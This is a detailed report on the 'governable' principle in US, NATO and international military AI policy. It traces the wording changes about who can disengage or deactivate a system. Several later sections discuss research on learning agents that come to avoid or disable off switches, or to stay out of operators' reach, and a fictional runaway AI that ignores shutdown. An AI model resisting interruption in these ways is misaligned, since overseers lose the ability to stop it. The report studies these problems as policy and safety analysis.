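# The "governable" principle in military AI: from the Defense Innovation Board to NATO and the Political Declaration

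## What is the governable principle, and which texts contain it?

The governable principle requires a military AI system to do its intended job, to be able to detect and avoid unintended effects, and to be stoppable when it doesn't behave as intended. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense, recommended it in October 2019 as one of five AI ethics principles. The department adopted a reworded version in February 2020. NATO adopted a version called "governability" in October 2021, and in 2023 the United States included the principle in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a statement of good practice that other governments can endorse.

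Each of these bodies changed the sentence it inherited. Every version keeps some duty to be able to stop a misbehaving system, but the phrase saying who or what stops it and the word naming escalation (a conflict growing in level or scope) as a reason to stop it do not appear in every version.

### The three parts

Maven, one of the Pentagon's best-known AI projects, illustrates the principle. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, says that Maven automatically identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts can go straight to whatever looks abnormal. Its intended function is to label those objects correctly in the conditions for which its developers tested it. Detecting and avoiding unintended effects would mean that something in or around the system picks up labeling errors, such as those caused by snow changing how everything looks,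 before an officer acts on them. Stopping, the fallback when good design and detection have both failed, would mean that the unit can take Maven out of use if the bad labels continue.

Unlike Maven, much military AI has nothing to do with fighting. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the press release that announced the 2020 version, applies the principles to both combat and non-combat functions. The Political Declaration is just as broad. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023), two Pentagon advisers, one of whom helped develop the Declaration, count payroll, accounting, recruiting and promotion software among the systems it covers. One sentence therefore has to fit both a payroll program and an armed drone, which probably helps explain why the wording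 is so general.

Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* summarizes the principle as an "off switch", a phrase from board member Danny Hillis. This is fine as shorthand, but it leaves out the principle's first two parts. It is also too narrow a description of stopping a system, because every version of the text includes both disengaging and deactivating it.

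Disengaging a system means taking it out of the task it is carrying out, without necessarily switching it off. Deactivating it means switching off the system or one of its functions. For example, a driver who taps the brake disengages the car's cruise control, which stops holding the speed but stays on and can be resumed with one press of a button. Pressing the off button deactivates it. The choice can matter a great deal with an armed drone, which can still fly home if its attack is called off but will crash if all its power is cut. But a disengaged drone is still running, and if the fault lies deep in its software, it may do something else that nobody wanted.

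These are the ordinary meanings of "disengage" and "deactivate"; the Defense Innovation Board's papers don't define either word. The supporting document to the board's *AI Principles* has a two-page glossary with entries for "regression testing" and "transfer learning", but none for these two words. Much of the later redrafting was to the disengagement clause, where both words appear.

The other four US principles are that AI should be responsible (people answer for what it does), equitable (free of unintended bias as far as possible), traceable (the relevant staff understand how it works and how its developers made it) and reliable (tested for well-defined uses). The department's leadership has since turned against the equitable principle. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* covers a January 2026 speech in which Secretary Pete Hegseth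 declared that "gone are the days of equitable AI". He did not mention the governable principle in that passage.

### Who wrote the texts, and what force they have

The Department of Defense set up the Defense Innovation Board, a civilian body, in 2016 to bring in ideas from business and technology. Its members over the years included former Google head Eric Schmidt, Michael Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The department asked the board for AI principles in July 2018. Over the next 15 months, the board heard more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comments and cut 25 draft principles down to five. Officials from partner countries sat in a working group that met every month, so some foreign governments had followed the project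 well before NATO wrote its own text.

The Defense Innovation Board's recommendations were advisory. In *AI Principles*, the board states that it "does not speak for DoD" and that the department alone decides what to do with the recommendations. The board no longer exists in its old form. The War Department (2026) announced in January that Hegseth was merging it with the older Defense Science Board.

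The War Department and the Department of Defense are the same institution. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that made "Department of War" a secondary title, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). The House of Representatives voted in July 2026 to put the new name into law, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026), but Congress had still not enacted the change in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). From here on, this report uses "Department of Defense" because that is the name on the 2019 and 2020 documents.

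The department's own version is internal policy, which is to say an instruction from the top of an organisation to the people below. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the principles by memorandum in February 2020. A second memorandum, from the Department of Defense (2021), gives a better idea of what such policy looks like in practice. The deputy secretary addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the heads of the defense agencies. It repeats all five principles, extends them to every AI capability in the department "of any scale", and gives a working council 90 days to produce a first plan for carrying them out and 150 days for a final one. People who work for the department have to take that seriously. But Congress did not enact the principles, and a later secretary can change course with another memorandum. Hegseth's AI strategy of January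 2026 took that form, and it restated what the department means by "Responsible AI", the programme that puts the principles into practice. (Weapons with autonomous functions also come under DoD Directive 3000.09, a separate internal policy that goes back to 2012.)

NATO's version is a promise among governments. The alliance's AI strategy lists six principles, one more than the American set because it adds lawfulness. It introduces them with the words "Allies and NATO commit", which is stronger language than advisers can use, but the strategy is not a treaty. NATO describes the principles as a baseline, notes that some allies already have national principles, and leaves all existing obligations unchanged. Each member has to turn the principles into instructions for its own forces.

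The Political Declaration covers the most countries but imposes the fewest legal obligations. Steene and Jenks say it is not legally binding and adds nothing to what states already owe under international law. States join by endorsing it, and say they will implement the listed measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and the text provides for no inspectors or penalties. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, overstates the Declaration's legal force by listing it as "enacted" and describing it as mandating oversight and testing.

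States may endorse the Political Declaration partly because it asks little of them. Vice President Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports 47 by the middle of that month, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) reports 54 in March 2024.

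In order, then:

- 31 October 2019: the Defense Innovation Board amends its draft text at a public meeting at Georgetown University in Washington and unanimously approves the final text.
- 21 February 2020: the Department of Defense adopts its own version, which it announces three days later.
- October 2021: NATO publishes its AI strategy, with governability among the six principles.
- 16 February 2023: the United States presents the Political Declaration at a summit in The Hague (the February text).
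- November 2023: a revised Declaration replaces it (the November text).

The governable principle has six wordings from just over four years, counting the board's draft. The 2021 memorandum repeats the 2020 version word for word, so it does not add another.

Of the versions that an institution approved, only the board's specifies who or what may stop a system, and only that version mentions escalation. The most specific version therefore has the least authority, and every body with some power to act on the principle chose less specific wording.

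### Why a changed word matters

A ministry's rulebook could say "The system must be able to shut down" or "The system should have safeguards, such as shutdown." Both sentences are invented for illustration. The first requires the ability to shut down, while the second recommends safeguards and gives shutdown as an example. Someone skimming the rulebook would miss the difference.

Now a contractor delivers a surveillance drone with an alarm, a good activity log and a software fence that keeps it inside a set area, but no means of shutting down. Under the first sentence, an inspector has to reject it. Under the second, which differs by only two small edits, the contractor can point out that the drone has three safeguards, that shutdown was only an example of one, and that "should" was only advice. Neither sentence specifies who or what does the shutting down, so the contractor can't know whether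 the ministry wanted a person or a machine to do it, or had no preference.

Government lawyers treat such words as signals of whether a document is meant to be binding. American guidance for negotiators is to keep "shall" and "agree" out of non-binding documents and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. A "should" in a diplomatic text is therefore very likely deliberate.

Small changes in one text also affect later ones, because drafters work from earlier texts. NATO based its principles partly on those its members already had. Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's paragraph on bias to the Pentagon's "equitable" principle and note that it closely resembles NATO's wording. A phrase that the Pentagon dropped in 2020 was missing from the most obvious model for later drafters, so someone would have had to think of it again and argue for restoring it.

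Not every change in wording has a motive behind it. When the deputy secretary's office reissued the five principles in 2021, the wording of two of them changed slightly. "The technology" that staff were to understand became "technology", and "their entire life-cycles" became "AI capabilities' entire life-cycle". Neither edit changes what systems can be built. The changes worth arguing about are those that would let a contractor deliver, or a commander use, a system that the earlier wording would have ruled out.

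## Why did the Defense Innovation Board add "human or automated" on the day it voted?

The board added the words because one member, the computer theorist Danny Hillis, wanted the principle to require that a person be able to switch off a military AI system. Eric Schmidt, the chairman, proposed wording that allowed either a person or a machine to do it, and the board approved the principles that morning. The Pentagon dropped the phrase the following February.

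### A study that followed a protest

In May 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Maven, which was evaluating drone footage of suspected terrorists. According to Klare's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use*, Google then said it wouldn't renew the contract and would never develop AI for weapons. The Defense Department, under Secretary Jim Mattis, turned to the board in July.

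Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, connects the two events. He says the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers, feared more refusals like Google's, and wanted to show that it took ethics seriously. The Defense Innovation Board gives a blander reason, that the department wanted a dialogue while the technology was still new. But the board also lists outside trust and better relations with private companies among its reasons for writing principles, so Klare is probably right about at least part of the motive. The board also had members from Google, including Schmidt and Milo Medin, one of the company's vice presidents.

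The board held its expert sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. It canceled the public half of the Harvard visit because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the required notice. The guests ranged from Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, to Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Board member Michael McQuade, who led the project, said they included "people who believe there is no ethical use of AI", according to an account of the meeting on the website of CSET, a Georgetown research center. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then scrutinized the draft principles for problems they might cause in operations. Heather Roff, an outside expert on the project, wrote the supporting document with members of the board's science and technology subcommittee.

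Some public commenters had already asked for ways to stop a system. The Arms Control Association, a US group that works to limit weapons, sent a statement on 9 August 2019, which appears in the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019). The association wanted human operators to have practical control over every AI-equipped weapon, and wanted any such weapon that lost contact with them to be "automatically disarmed or recalled to base". Klare had a stake in the outcome he reported on, because he was a visiting fellow at the association and attended one of the board's expert sessions.

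The association's two requests address different failures. An operator with a remote switch can stop a drone that goes after the wrong target, as long as the radio works. If the enemy jams the radio, the switch is useless, and only something on board can bring the drone home. Losing contact is enough to trigger that return, even if the drone has done nothing wrong.

Other submissions addressed the problem less directly. The International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments to decide how much "ability to deactivate" they need for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Jonathan Rodriguez, a manager at Snap, submitted a short story in which an official clicks "shutdown" on a runaway AI and nothing happens.

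### The draft text and the final text

Breaking Defense, a defense news site, printed the clause as it stood before the meeting and the new phrase, which changed only the wording about stopping a system.

| Part of the principle | Draft text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Intended job | "designed and engineered to fulfill their intended function" | Same |
| Detection | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption" | Same |
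| Stopping | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems" |
| Trigger | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Same |

The draft said that "DoD AI systems" should have the ability to detect and avoid harm and to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems. Read literally, this requires the AI itself to shut systems down, which rules out a drone that its operator can shut down by radio but that cannot shut itself down. Breaking Defense read the draft as asking for AI that diagnoses its own faults and deactivates whatever is causing them, which it called beyond the AI of 2019.

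The drafters probably didn't mean that a system should stop itself. They would more naturally have written "themselves" for that, and "deployed systems" suggests the viewpoint of someone outside the systems. McQuade said the principle should "allow us to be able to disengage and deactivate" unintended behavior, according to Federal News Network, and "us" presumably means people. Medin told reporters that the original wording already let a human do it. That may well have been the intention, but the draft clause doesn't mention a human.

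The amendment fixed this by turning the verbs into nouns. The only available subject for "disengage" was the AI system, but "disengagement" needs no subject, which left room to specify who or what does the stopping. Under the new wording, a person or a machine can stop the system, which previously had to stop itself. The drone with the radio switch now satisfies the disengagement clause, although its makers still have to give it some ability to detect harm.

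The edit made the sentence grammatically inconsistent, shifting from an ability "to detect" to an ability "for" disengagement, probably because the committee was rewriting it aloud.

### What each member argued

The AI principles were the sixth vote on the morning's agenda and had a half-hour slot, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", mainly among seven members. Hillis was one of five members attending by phone, and technical difficulties hampered the debate. The minutes don't record anyone's arguments, so those have to come from the reporters who covered the meeting.

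Hillis had built AI systems and distrusted them. He told the board that they develop behavior their designers can't easily predict, and that some of it is self-preserving. He had tried to govern such systems and watched them find "very tricky ways around the rules". So he asked for an explicit statement that "all DoD AI systems should have a reliable need for deactivation by a human", as Defense Daily (2019) quoted him. "Need" is almost certainly a mishearing of "means" over a bad phone line.

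His argument is a reason to have a person control the off switch. If designers can't predict what a system will do, they can't give an automatic monitor a full list of things to watch for. A person may notice a drone doing something strange that nobody thought to list. "Reliable" mattered too, because a system that gets around its rules might also get around its off switch, as the one in Rodriguez's story did.

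Federal News Network describes Hillis's request differently, as an off switch that works "automatically or manually". That seems to describe what the board eventually adopted rather than what Hillis asked for. Defense Daily quotes him directly on deactivation by a human, and Medin's account of his request agrees.

Schmidt, who called the matter the "off button concern", proposed the compromise of adding language under which either a human or an automatic system could deactivate an AI system that was acting out of order. The proposal was surprising coming from him, because Federal News Network also quotes him describing human control and human responsibility as a line that "should not be crossed". He may have thought that the "responsible" principle already protected that line, although you can hold an officer responsible for a drone without giving the officer any way to stop it.

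Speed is the best argument for letting a machine stop an AI weapon. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes the debate as seeming to center on whether AI weapons would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which would often defeat the purpose of having them. This is a real problem, but it is a reason to add an automatic stop while keeping the human one. If a missile-defense system started firing at airliners, an automatic cut-out might stop it after the first shot, while a person would take a minute. But if the cut-out failed, everyone would still want a person to have a switch.

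Medin told reporters that an automatic stop needn't be an AI. Conventional software could monitor the AI and apply fixed if-then rules, on a separate processor if necessary, or hardware could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense gave the example of interrupter gear on old fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. Amir Husain of the AI company SparkCognition had described something similar in the public comments, a simple and transparent program that filters a neural network's proposed actions.

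Such devices are attractive because engineers can predict what they'll do. An interrupter gear won't learn to circumvent anything, but it protects only the propeller. A rule-based monitor catches the failures that somebody wrote rules for, but Hillis was worried about the ones nobody had foreseen.

Medin played down the amendment. He said the draft already covered human switches, and Hillis simply "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". Klare treats it as more significant, writing that some members argued the draft left too much to chance. He doesn't name them, but the description fits Hillis.

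McQuade told reporters that whether a person or a machine deactivates the system was "probably not as relevant" as the general principle that somebody or something must. He also said the wording was neutral about whether a human, a simple automatic system or an AI does it. So "automated", as McQuade understood it, includes one AI shutting down another, which is much more permissive than Medin's gears and if-then rules.

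The minutes also list Richard Murray, Daniela Rus and Jen Pahlka among those who debated the question, but don't give their positions. The board then approved the principles by unanimous voice vote. Because the minutes show only one vote, on all five principles together, we can't tell how many members liked the new phrase. Hillis, for example, could have voted yes while still preferring his own version.

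### What Hillis got

He got the word "human". He didn't get a guaranteed human switch, because the word after it is "or".

The final text allows an armed drone that has either an automatic cut-out or a switch for its operator, and rules out only a drone with neither. Hillis's request would also have ruled out a drone with a cut-out but no switch that a person can use. He had most reason to fear that drone, because nobody can stop it if it misbehaves in a way the cut-out wasn't built to catch.

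The Arms Control Association didn't get its guarantee either. The second drone has no automatic stop, so it continues its mission if it loses contact with its operator. Losing contact doesn't trigger the clause, because a drone that loses its radio link and keeps flying its mission as designed hasn't shown any unintended behavior.

The phrase "for human or automated disengagement" can also be read more strongly, as requiring a system to allow both, just as a ticket good "for bus or train travel" lets the passenger choose either. On that reading, Hillis would have won the argument. But McQuade said right after the vote that the wording was neutral about who or what controls the switch, and a contractor who had left out the human switch would surely quote him in defense. The board could have removed the ambiguity by writing "human and automated", or by requiring a human switch for every system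 and an automatic one wherever people are too slow.

The board had a reason to avoid such a strict rule. In a footnote to the supporting document, it considers whether the department should design AI systems that can be "disabled completely". It points out that the military already has non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, so a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". It also grants that worries about AI learning to disobey commands are "not unreasonable", and says it worded the principle to balance these concerns. The footnote doesn't mention the amendment, so it doesn't show what members meant by "or", but it suggests that the board wasn't trying to require that every system could be switched off at any moment.

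This is a fair point about a missile in its last seconds of flight, but a much weaker one about a payroll program or a surveillance drone that stays up all day, because a human-operated switch has few drawbacks in those systems. The board wrote one clause for all of them and set the requirement low enough for the missile to meet.

### Versions in the press

The late change confused the news coverage. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) gives the draft clause as the board's recommendation and omits the amendment. FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* also prints the draft clause, but reports that the board agreed to add language about humans or automatic functions. Both reporters presumably worked from the text the board took into the meeting.

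VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* also made a mistake, reporting that the board agreed to add "for human disengagement of deployed systems", with no mention of automation. Anyone who read only that article would think Hillis had won outright, while a Nextgov reader wouldn't know there had been an argument.

The correct text, with "human or automated", is in the board's *AI Principles* and in *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), a news story the Department of Defense published the day after the vote.

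## What failures did the board have in mind, and how were systems to be stopped?

The Defense Innovation Board worried mainly about two kinds of failure. An AI system might keep operating in conditions it was not designed for, or it might react to an adversary's machines so fast that a conflict escalated before people could intervene. The disengagement clause gives little detail about either, since it names escalation and covers the rest with "other behavior". The board goes into more detail in about three pages of the supporting document, where it assumes that AI systems will fail and may do so "in surprising ways".

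A hypothetical drone illustrates the board's measures. It patrols desert roads, counts military trucks and sends the totals to headquarters. Its makers designed and tested it for clear weather over sand, which is its domain of use. When it follows a convoy into snowy mountains near a hostile neighbor's border, it starts reporting snow-covered boulders as trucks.

### Harm without casualties

In footnote 84 of the supporting document, the board explains that "harm" means harm to persons under the equitable principle, but under the governable principle it may also mean harm to the department's "technical infrastructure, communications, or ability to conduct operations or make decisions". The drone's mistake can therefore count as "unintended harm" even though the drone is unarmed and the mistake injures nobody. If its report of 300 nonexistent trucks leads a general to move a brigade, the drone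 has harmed the department's ability to make decisions. If it sends so many pictures of boulders that other units can't get through on the radio, it has harmed communications.

This wider meaning suits a principle that has to cover payroll software as well as weapons, but it makes the duty to detect harm much harder to fulfill. A drone's sensors can detect that it is about to hit a cliff, but not that a general has drawn the wrong conclusion. All the harms that the footnote adds are to the department itself. If the drone brought down a village's power line, the damage would more naturally fall under "disruption", the word that follows "harm" in the clause.

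### Machines reacting to machines

In footnote 85, the board declined to require that every AI system can be "disabled completely". The footnote also describes the failure that prompted this discussion, a "flash crash" between AIs. In a stock market, a flash crash is a sudden plunge that trading programs make worse by reacting to one another's sales.

The drone could start a military version. Suppose the neighbor's automated air defense detects it near the border and locks on with radar. The drone's self-protection software treats the radar as an attack and jams it. The air defense treats the jamming as the start of a raid and alerts its missile batteries, all within two seconds. Nobody on either side intended this result, but each system has worked as designed, so a monitor that checked the drone for faults would find none.

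The board's precedent, non-AI systems that cannot be recalled, is weaker than it looks. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but the gunners know roughly where it will land, and its target won't change in flight. An AI system can do something new after it can no longer be called back, which is a good reason to hold it to a higher standard.

The board's appendix on the law of war also includes a middle option. It quotes the Pentagon's legal manual, which suggests that people using weapons with autonomous functions might build them to "deactivate automatically after a certain period of time". A timer needs no radio link and no judgment about whether anything has gone wrong. It wouldn't have prevented the two-second exchange at the border, but it would have limited how long the drone spent reporting boulders.

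### Where the board raises escalation

"Escalatory" was not a stray word in the principle. The supporting document comes back to the subject repeatedly:

- The principle names "unintended escalatory" behavior as a reason to disengage or deactivate a system.
- The opening chapter warns that poorly understood systems, working under time pressure and closely connected to one another, could cause a "flash war".
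- The same chapter lists escalation among the things that set the department apart, since a failure of deterrence can have consequences that "do not exist outside of the military sphere".
- The explanation of the *responsible* principle asks for "off-ramps", meaning political or diplomatic ways out of a growing conflict.
- The explanation of the *governable* principle tells the department to consider "unintended interactions with adversary systems, such as escalatory dynamics".
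- Recommendation 5 asks the Pentagon's policy office and its Office of Net Assessment, an in-house strategy think tank, to fund research on competition and escalation between AI systems.

A 2019 Brookings commentary emphasized the same worry, that weapons might learn to attack targets the military hadn't approved and so escalate a conflict.

The board's most practical ideas concern off-ramps, or ways to de-escalate a conflict. Diplomats need time to work these out and communicate them, and fast-moving AI systems may not leave them any. The board therefore cites stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices hit a preset threshold. It suggests three similar measures for the military: limiting the kind or amount of force a system may use, separating AI cyber systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorization.

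Unlike an ordinary fault detector, a circuit breaker responds to the price, so nobody has to work out which trading program, if any, is to blame. A similar rule for the drone might allow one burst of jamming and then require an officer's permission for a second. That would interrupt the exchange at the border even though both machines were working properly.

But the board only asks the department to "consider" such measures, and it does so under a different principle, so an engineer looking up "governable" could easily miss them. Recommendation 5, the only one of the twelve that mentions escalation, proposes funding research by strategists but not building anything.

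A footnote to the same passage covers the extreme case, an AI-based system for nuclear command that two scholars associated with the Air Force had proposed in August 2019. The system would be similar to Russia's "dead hand", which can order retaliation if the leadership is dead. The board reports that the idea met "serious skepticism", including from the head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

### Containing a failure

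The first engineering measure is a list of the ways a system can fail and the type, number and scale of the harms that could follow. The board wants users as well as designers to have the list, and gives four examples, all of which could affect the drone.

| Type of failure | What it could look like on the drone |
|---|---|
| An adversary attacks or manipulates the system | Soldiers paint patterns on truck roofs that make the software see empty road |
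| Something its designers left out of their model affects it | Snow changes how everything looks |
| The system modifies itself | The drone keeps learning in flight and picks up a bad habit |
| People and the system work badly together | Analysts stop checking the totals because they have been right for months |

Engineers can use a catalogue of failures to decide which stopping mechanisms to build. Only the second failure has much to do with where the drone is flying, so confining it to the desert would do little about the other three. The catalogue will be incomplete if systems fail in surprising ways.

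Isolation and graceful failure limit the damage from failures that nobody listed. The board recommends both in a single sentence, for complex systems and "systems of systems", but doesn't define isolation or graceful failure. In ordinary engineering, isolation means cutting a faulty part off from the rest, and graceful failure means losing one function without losing them all. Headquarters could isolate the drone by disconnecting its truck counts from the software that plans troop movements. The drone would fail gracefully if it stopped counting but kept flying and sending video that an analyst could use.

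Elsewhere in the document, the board admits that testing every combination of connected systems "may in fact be impossible". Isolation is therefore more valuable than the board's single sentence on it suggests. If nobody can test how a drone, its planning software and a dozen other programs will behave together, someone needs to be able to disconnect them.

### Leaving the domain of use

The next measure would act earlier. The board says that, depending on the risk, AI systems "need to know when they do not know something" and must detect when they leave their intended domain of use. They should then either "reach back" to a human operator for guidance or halt.

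Over the mountains, the drone would detect that the ground no longer resembled anything in its tests. It could send an operator a picture and request approval to continue. This works well if the radio is good and the operator has time, but three operators overseeing 200 drones can't answer them all if they hit the same snowstorm. The board says that people can't be "in the loop" all the time because of the scale, time and cost involved.

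A system can halt without an operator, but somebody has to decide in advance what halting means. A truck-counting program on a server can stop running, but a drone that stops in midair falls, so its makers would have to choose between circling, landing and flying home. Near a hostile border, circling might be the worst of the three. The board leaves such choices to the designers of each system. It adds in a footnote that the whole measure matters most for high-risk uses of immature technology, and less for low-risk uses of mature technology.

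The board's last and easiest measure is for the department not to use a system if the people who would use it can see that deploying it fully may cause unintended harm. For example, a commander who had read the drone's test reports would not send it into the mountains.

### Why a learning system may come to avoid interruption

Suppose the operators take over and turn the drone around whenever it heads for the snow. They can do this indefinitely if its software stopped learning before it entered service, but if the software is still learning, it will also learn from each takeover.

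The board wanted systems to permit "safe interruptibility" where appropriate, and called this "no easy task" for systems that continually learn. The term comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually comes to favor the ones that bring the highest rewards. It is easy to give such a program an off switch but hard to train it so that it doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

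*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. If we count each trip as one job, the reward for carrying now averages 0.5, less than for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, the opposite of what its designers wanted. This happens because the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its environment, and it requires no desire to survive. By the same logic, a robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable it.

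The solution has two parts. The first treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy, the rule that selects an agent's action in every situation. When an operator presses the button, a second policy, such as "turn around and fly home", selects the drone's actions. The learning program processes the flight home as if it were the drone's own choice.

The second part is to choose a learning rule that doesn't hold the interruption against whatever the agent was doing before. Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and both adjust it after every step. They differ in how they count the future:

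- **Q-learning:** the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the *best* action available next.
- **Sarsa:** the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the action the agent *actually takes* next.

Suppose the drone can reach the convoy along a ridge, where its radio works and operators can turn it back, or through a valley, where the signal fades and they can't. Under Sarsa, the ridge route's score falls each time operators take over, until the drone prefers the valley. Under Q-learning, takeovers don't lower the ridge route's score, because the update uses the value of the best action the drone could have taken there rather than the action the operator imposed.

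The numbers in one of their proofs fit this choice. The drone gets a reward of 1 per step on the ridge and 0.9 in the valley, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Without takeovers, the ridge is worth 2 and the valley 1.8, so the drone should fly the ridge. If operators take over at least half the time at one point on the ridge, and the drone gets no reward for that step, the ridge is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the takeovers into account therefore picks the valley, while one that ignores them stays on the ridge, where its operators can reach it.

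Sarsa needs only a small change so that, when an operator takes over, it updates its estimate with an action the drone's own policy would have selected instead of the one the operator imposed. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealized agent too powerful to run on any real computer, to address the worry that a superintelligent machine would have to resist shutdown.

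Constant interruption can keep an agent from exploring enough to learn its job, so the proofs require the button to fail some of the time, though less often as training goes on. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant set to 1, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more dependable but leaves the agent less room to explore. That failure rate is acceptable in a simulator, but Danny Hillis, who had asked the board for a *reliable* means of deactivation, would probably not have accepted it on an armed drone.

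### What later work found

The board wrote that this research "also extends to multi-agent and dynamic environments", which made it attractive for military use. That claim was overstated. The paper it cited, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), finds that the 2016 definition "does not naturally extend" to several agents and replaces it with a new one.

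El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, so Adam becomes afraid to brake at all, even though his brakes still work. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, agents that can see one another's actions can avoid such effects. Under the same conditions, agents that see only their own actions can't, unless they can also detect interruptions and discard what they observed during them. A squadron of learning drones would therefore need a shared signal that one of them had been under human control.

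Even for a single agent, safe interruption depends heavily on the learning method. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a test in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and has a 50% chance of being permanently stopped on the way. The agent earns the highest reward by taking a detour to step on a button that disables the interruption. They tried two recent deep-learning agents on this and other safety tests, and neither solved the set satisfactorily. They also noted that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, aren't safely interruptible without changes. Developers now use such methods in much of the reinforcement learning for language models, so the favorable result for Q-learning doesn't automatically apply there.

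Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, confirmed that some learning methods ignore interruptions completely while others try to avoid them, to varying degrees. The usual division between methods like Q-learning and methods like Sarsa didn't predict how a method would behave. They also found that an agent that ignores every kind of interference won't learn to avoid damaging itself. Such an agent won't learn from correction either, so a drone that ignores takeovers will keep heading for the snow, and its operators will have to keep turning it around.

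More recent guidance relies less on what the agent has learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that work outside an agent's reasoning and escalate from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating and finally terminating it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) says that automated overseers may also need permission to stop agents, because such overseers can react faster than people. This is close to the board's "human or automated" wording.

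### Could a system of 2019 notice that it was failing?

Most of this depends on detection, which AI was bad at. Breaking Defense, which had said that self-diagnosis was beyond the AI of 2019, added that unintended consequences are hard to predict "by definition". The board concedes that people may find it increasingly difficult to tell when a machine-learning system is failing or outside its domain of use, and that even defining the domain can be "incredibly difficult" for systems that keep learning. The software may report as much confidence when it mistakes boulders for trucks as when it identifies trucks correctly.

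Milo Medin's answer, that ordinary if-then software could monitor the AI, requires much less. A monitor on the drone could compare its position with a map of the area where its makers had tested it, and send it home when it reached the edge. The monitor wouldn't need to recognize a truck or have any information about what the AI was doing. It would have turned the drone back before the first boulder came into view, and engineers could easily have built it in 2019.

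A simple monitor installed next to the AI also fits the wording of the principle, which requires "DoD AI systems" to detect harm. The board uses that term for systems that may have "an AI component within an overall system", so the monitor counts as part of the system that must detect harm.

The reply works for any limit an engineer can specify, such as a boundary, a maximum altitude or a number of jamming bursts per minute. But it doesn't enable the drone to detect conditions it can't handle. If snow fell on the desert, the drone would still be within the mapped area, so the monitor wouldn't stop it from counting boulders.

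## What did the Pentagon change when it adopted the principle in 2020?

The Pentagon turned the board's recommendation into a commitment, but it removed the words "human or automated", which the board had added on the day it voted, and "escalatory or other". Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers, but the public record contains no specific reason for either deletion.

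### Six edits to one sentence

The governable principle is a single sentence in both versions. The department changed it in six places before announcing it on 24 February 2020.

| Board's final text (2019) | Department's text (2020) | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| "should be designed and engineered" | "The Department will design and engineer" | Strengthens it |
| "DoD AI systems" | "AI capabilities" | Mostly rephrases it |
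| "intended function" | "intended functions" | Rephrases it |
| "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" | Broadens it, but makes it vaguer |
| "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | Weakens it somewhat |
| "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" | Same scope, without the named example |

The board could only advise, so it wrote that AI systems "should be designed" a certain way without specifying who would design them. The department named itself and changed "should" to "will", the word it normally uses to impose requirements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised DoD Directive 3000.09, uses "will" for the duties to test weapons, train people on them and follow the law of war. Companies build much of the military's AI, but the new sentence doesn't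 mention them, so the department has to pass the duty on through its contracts.

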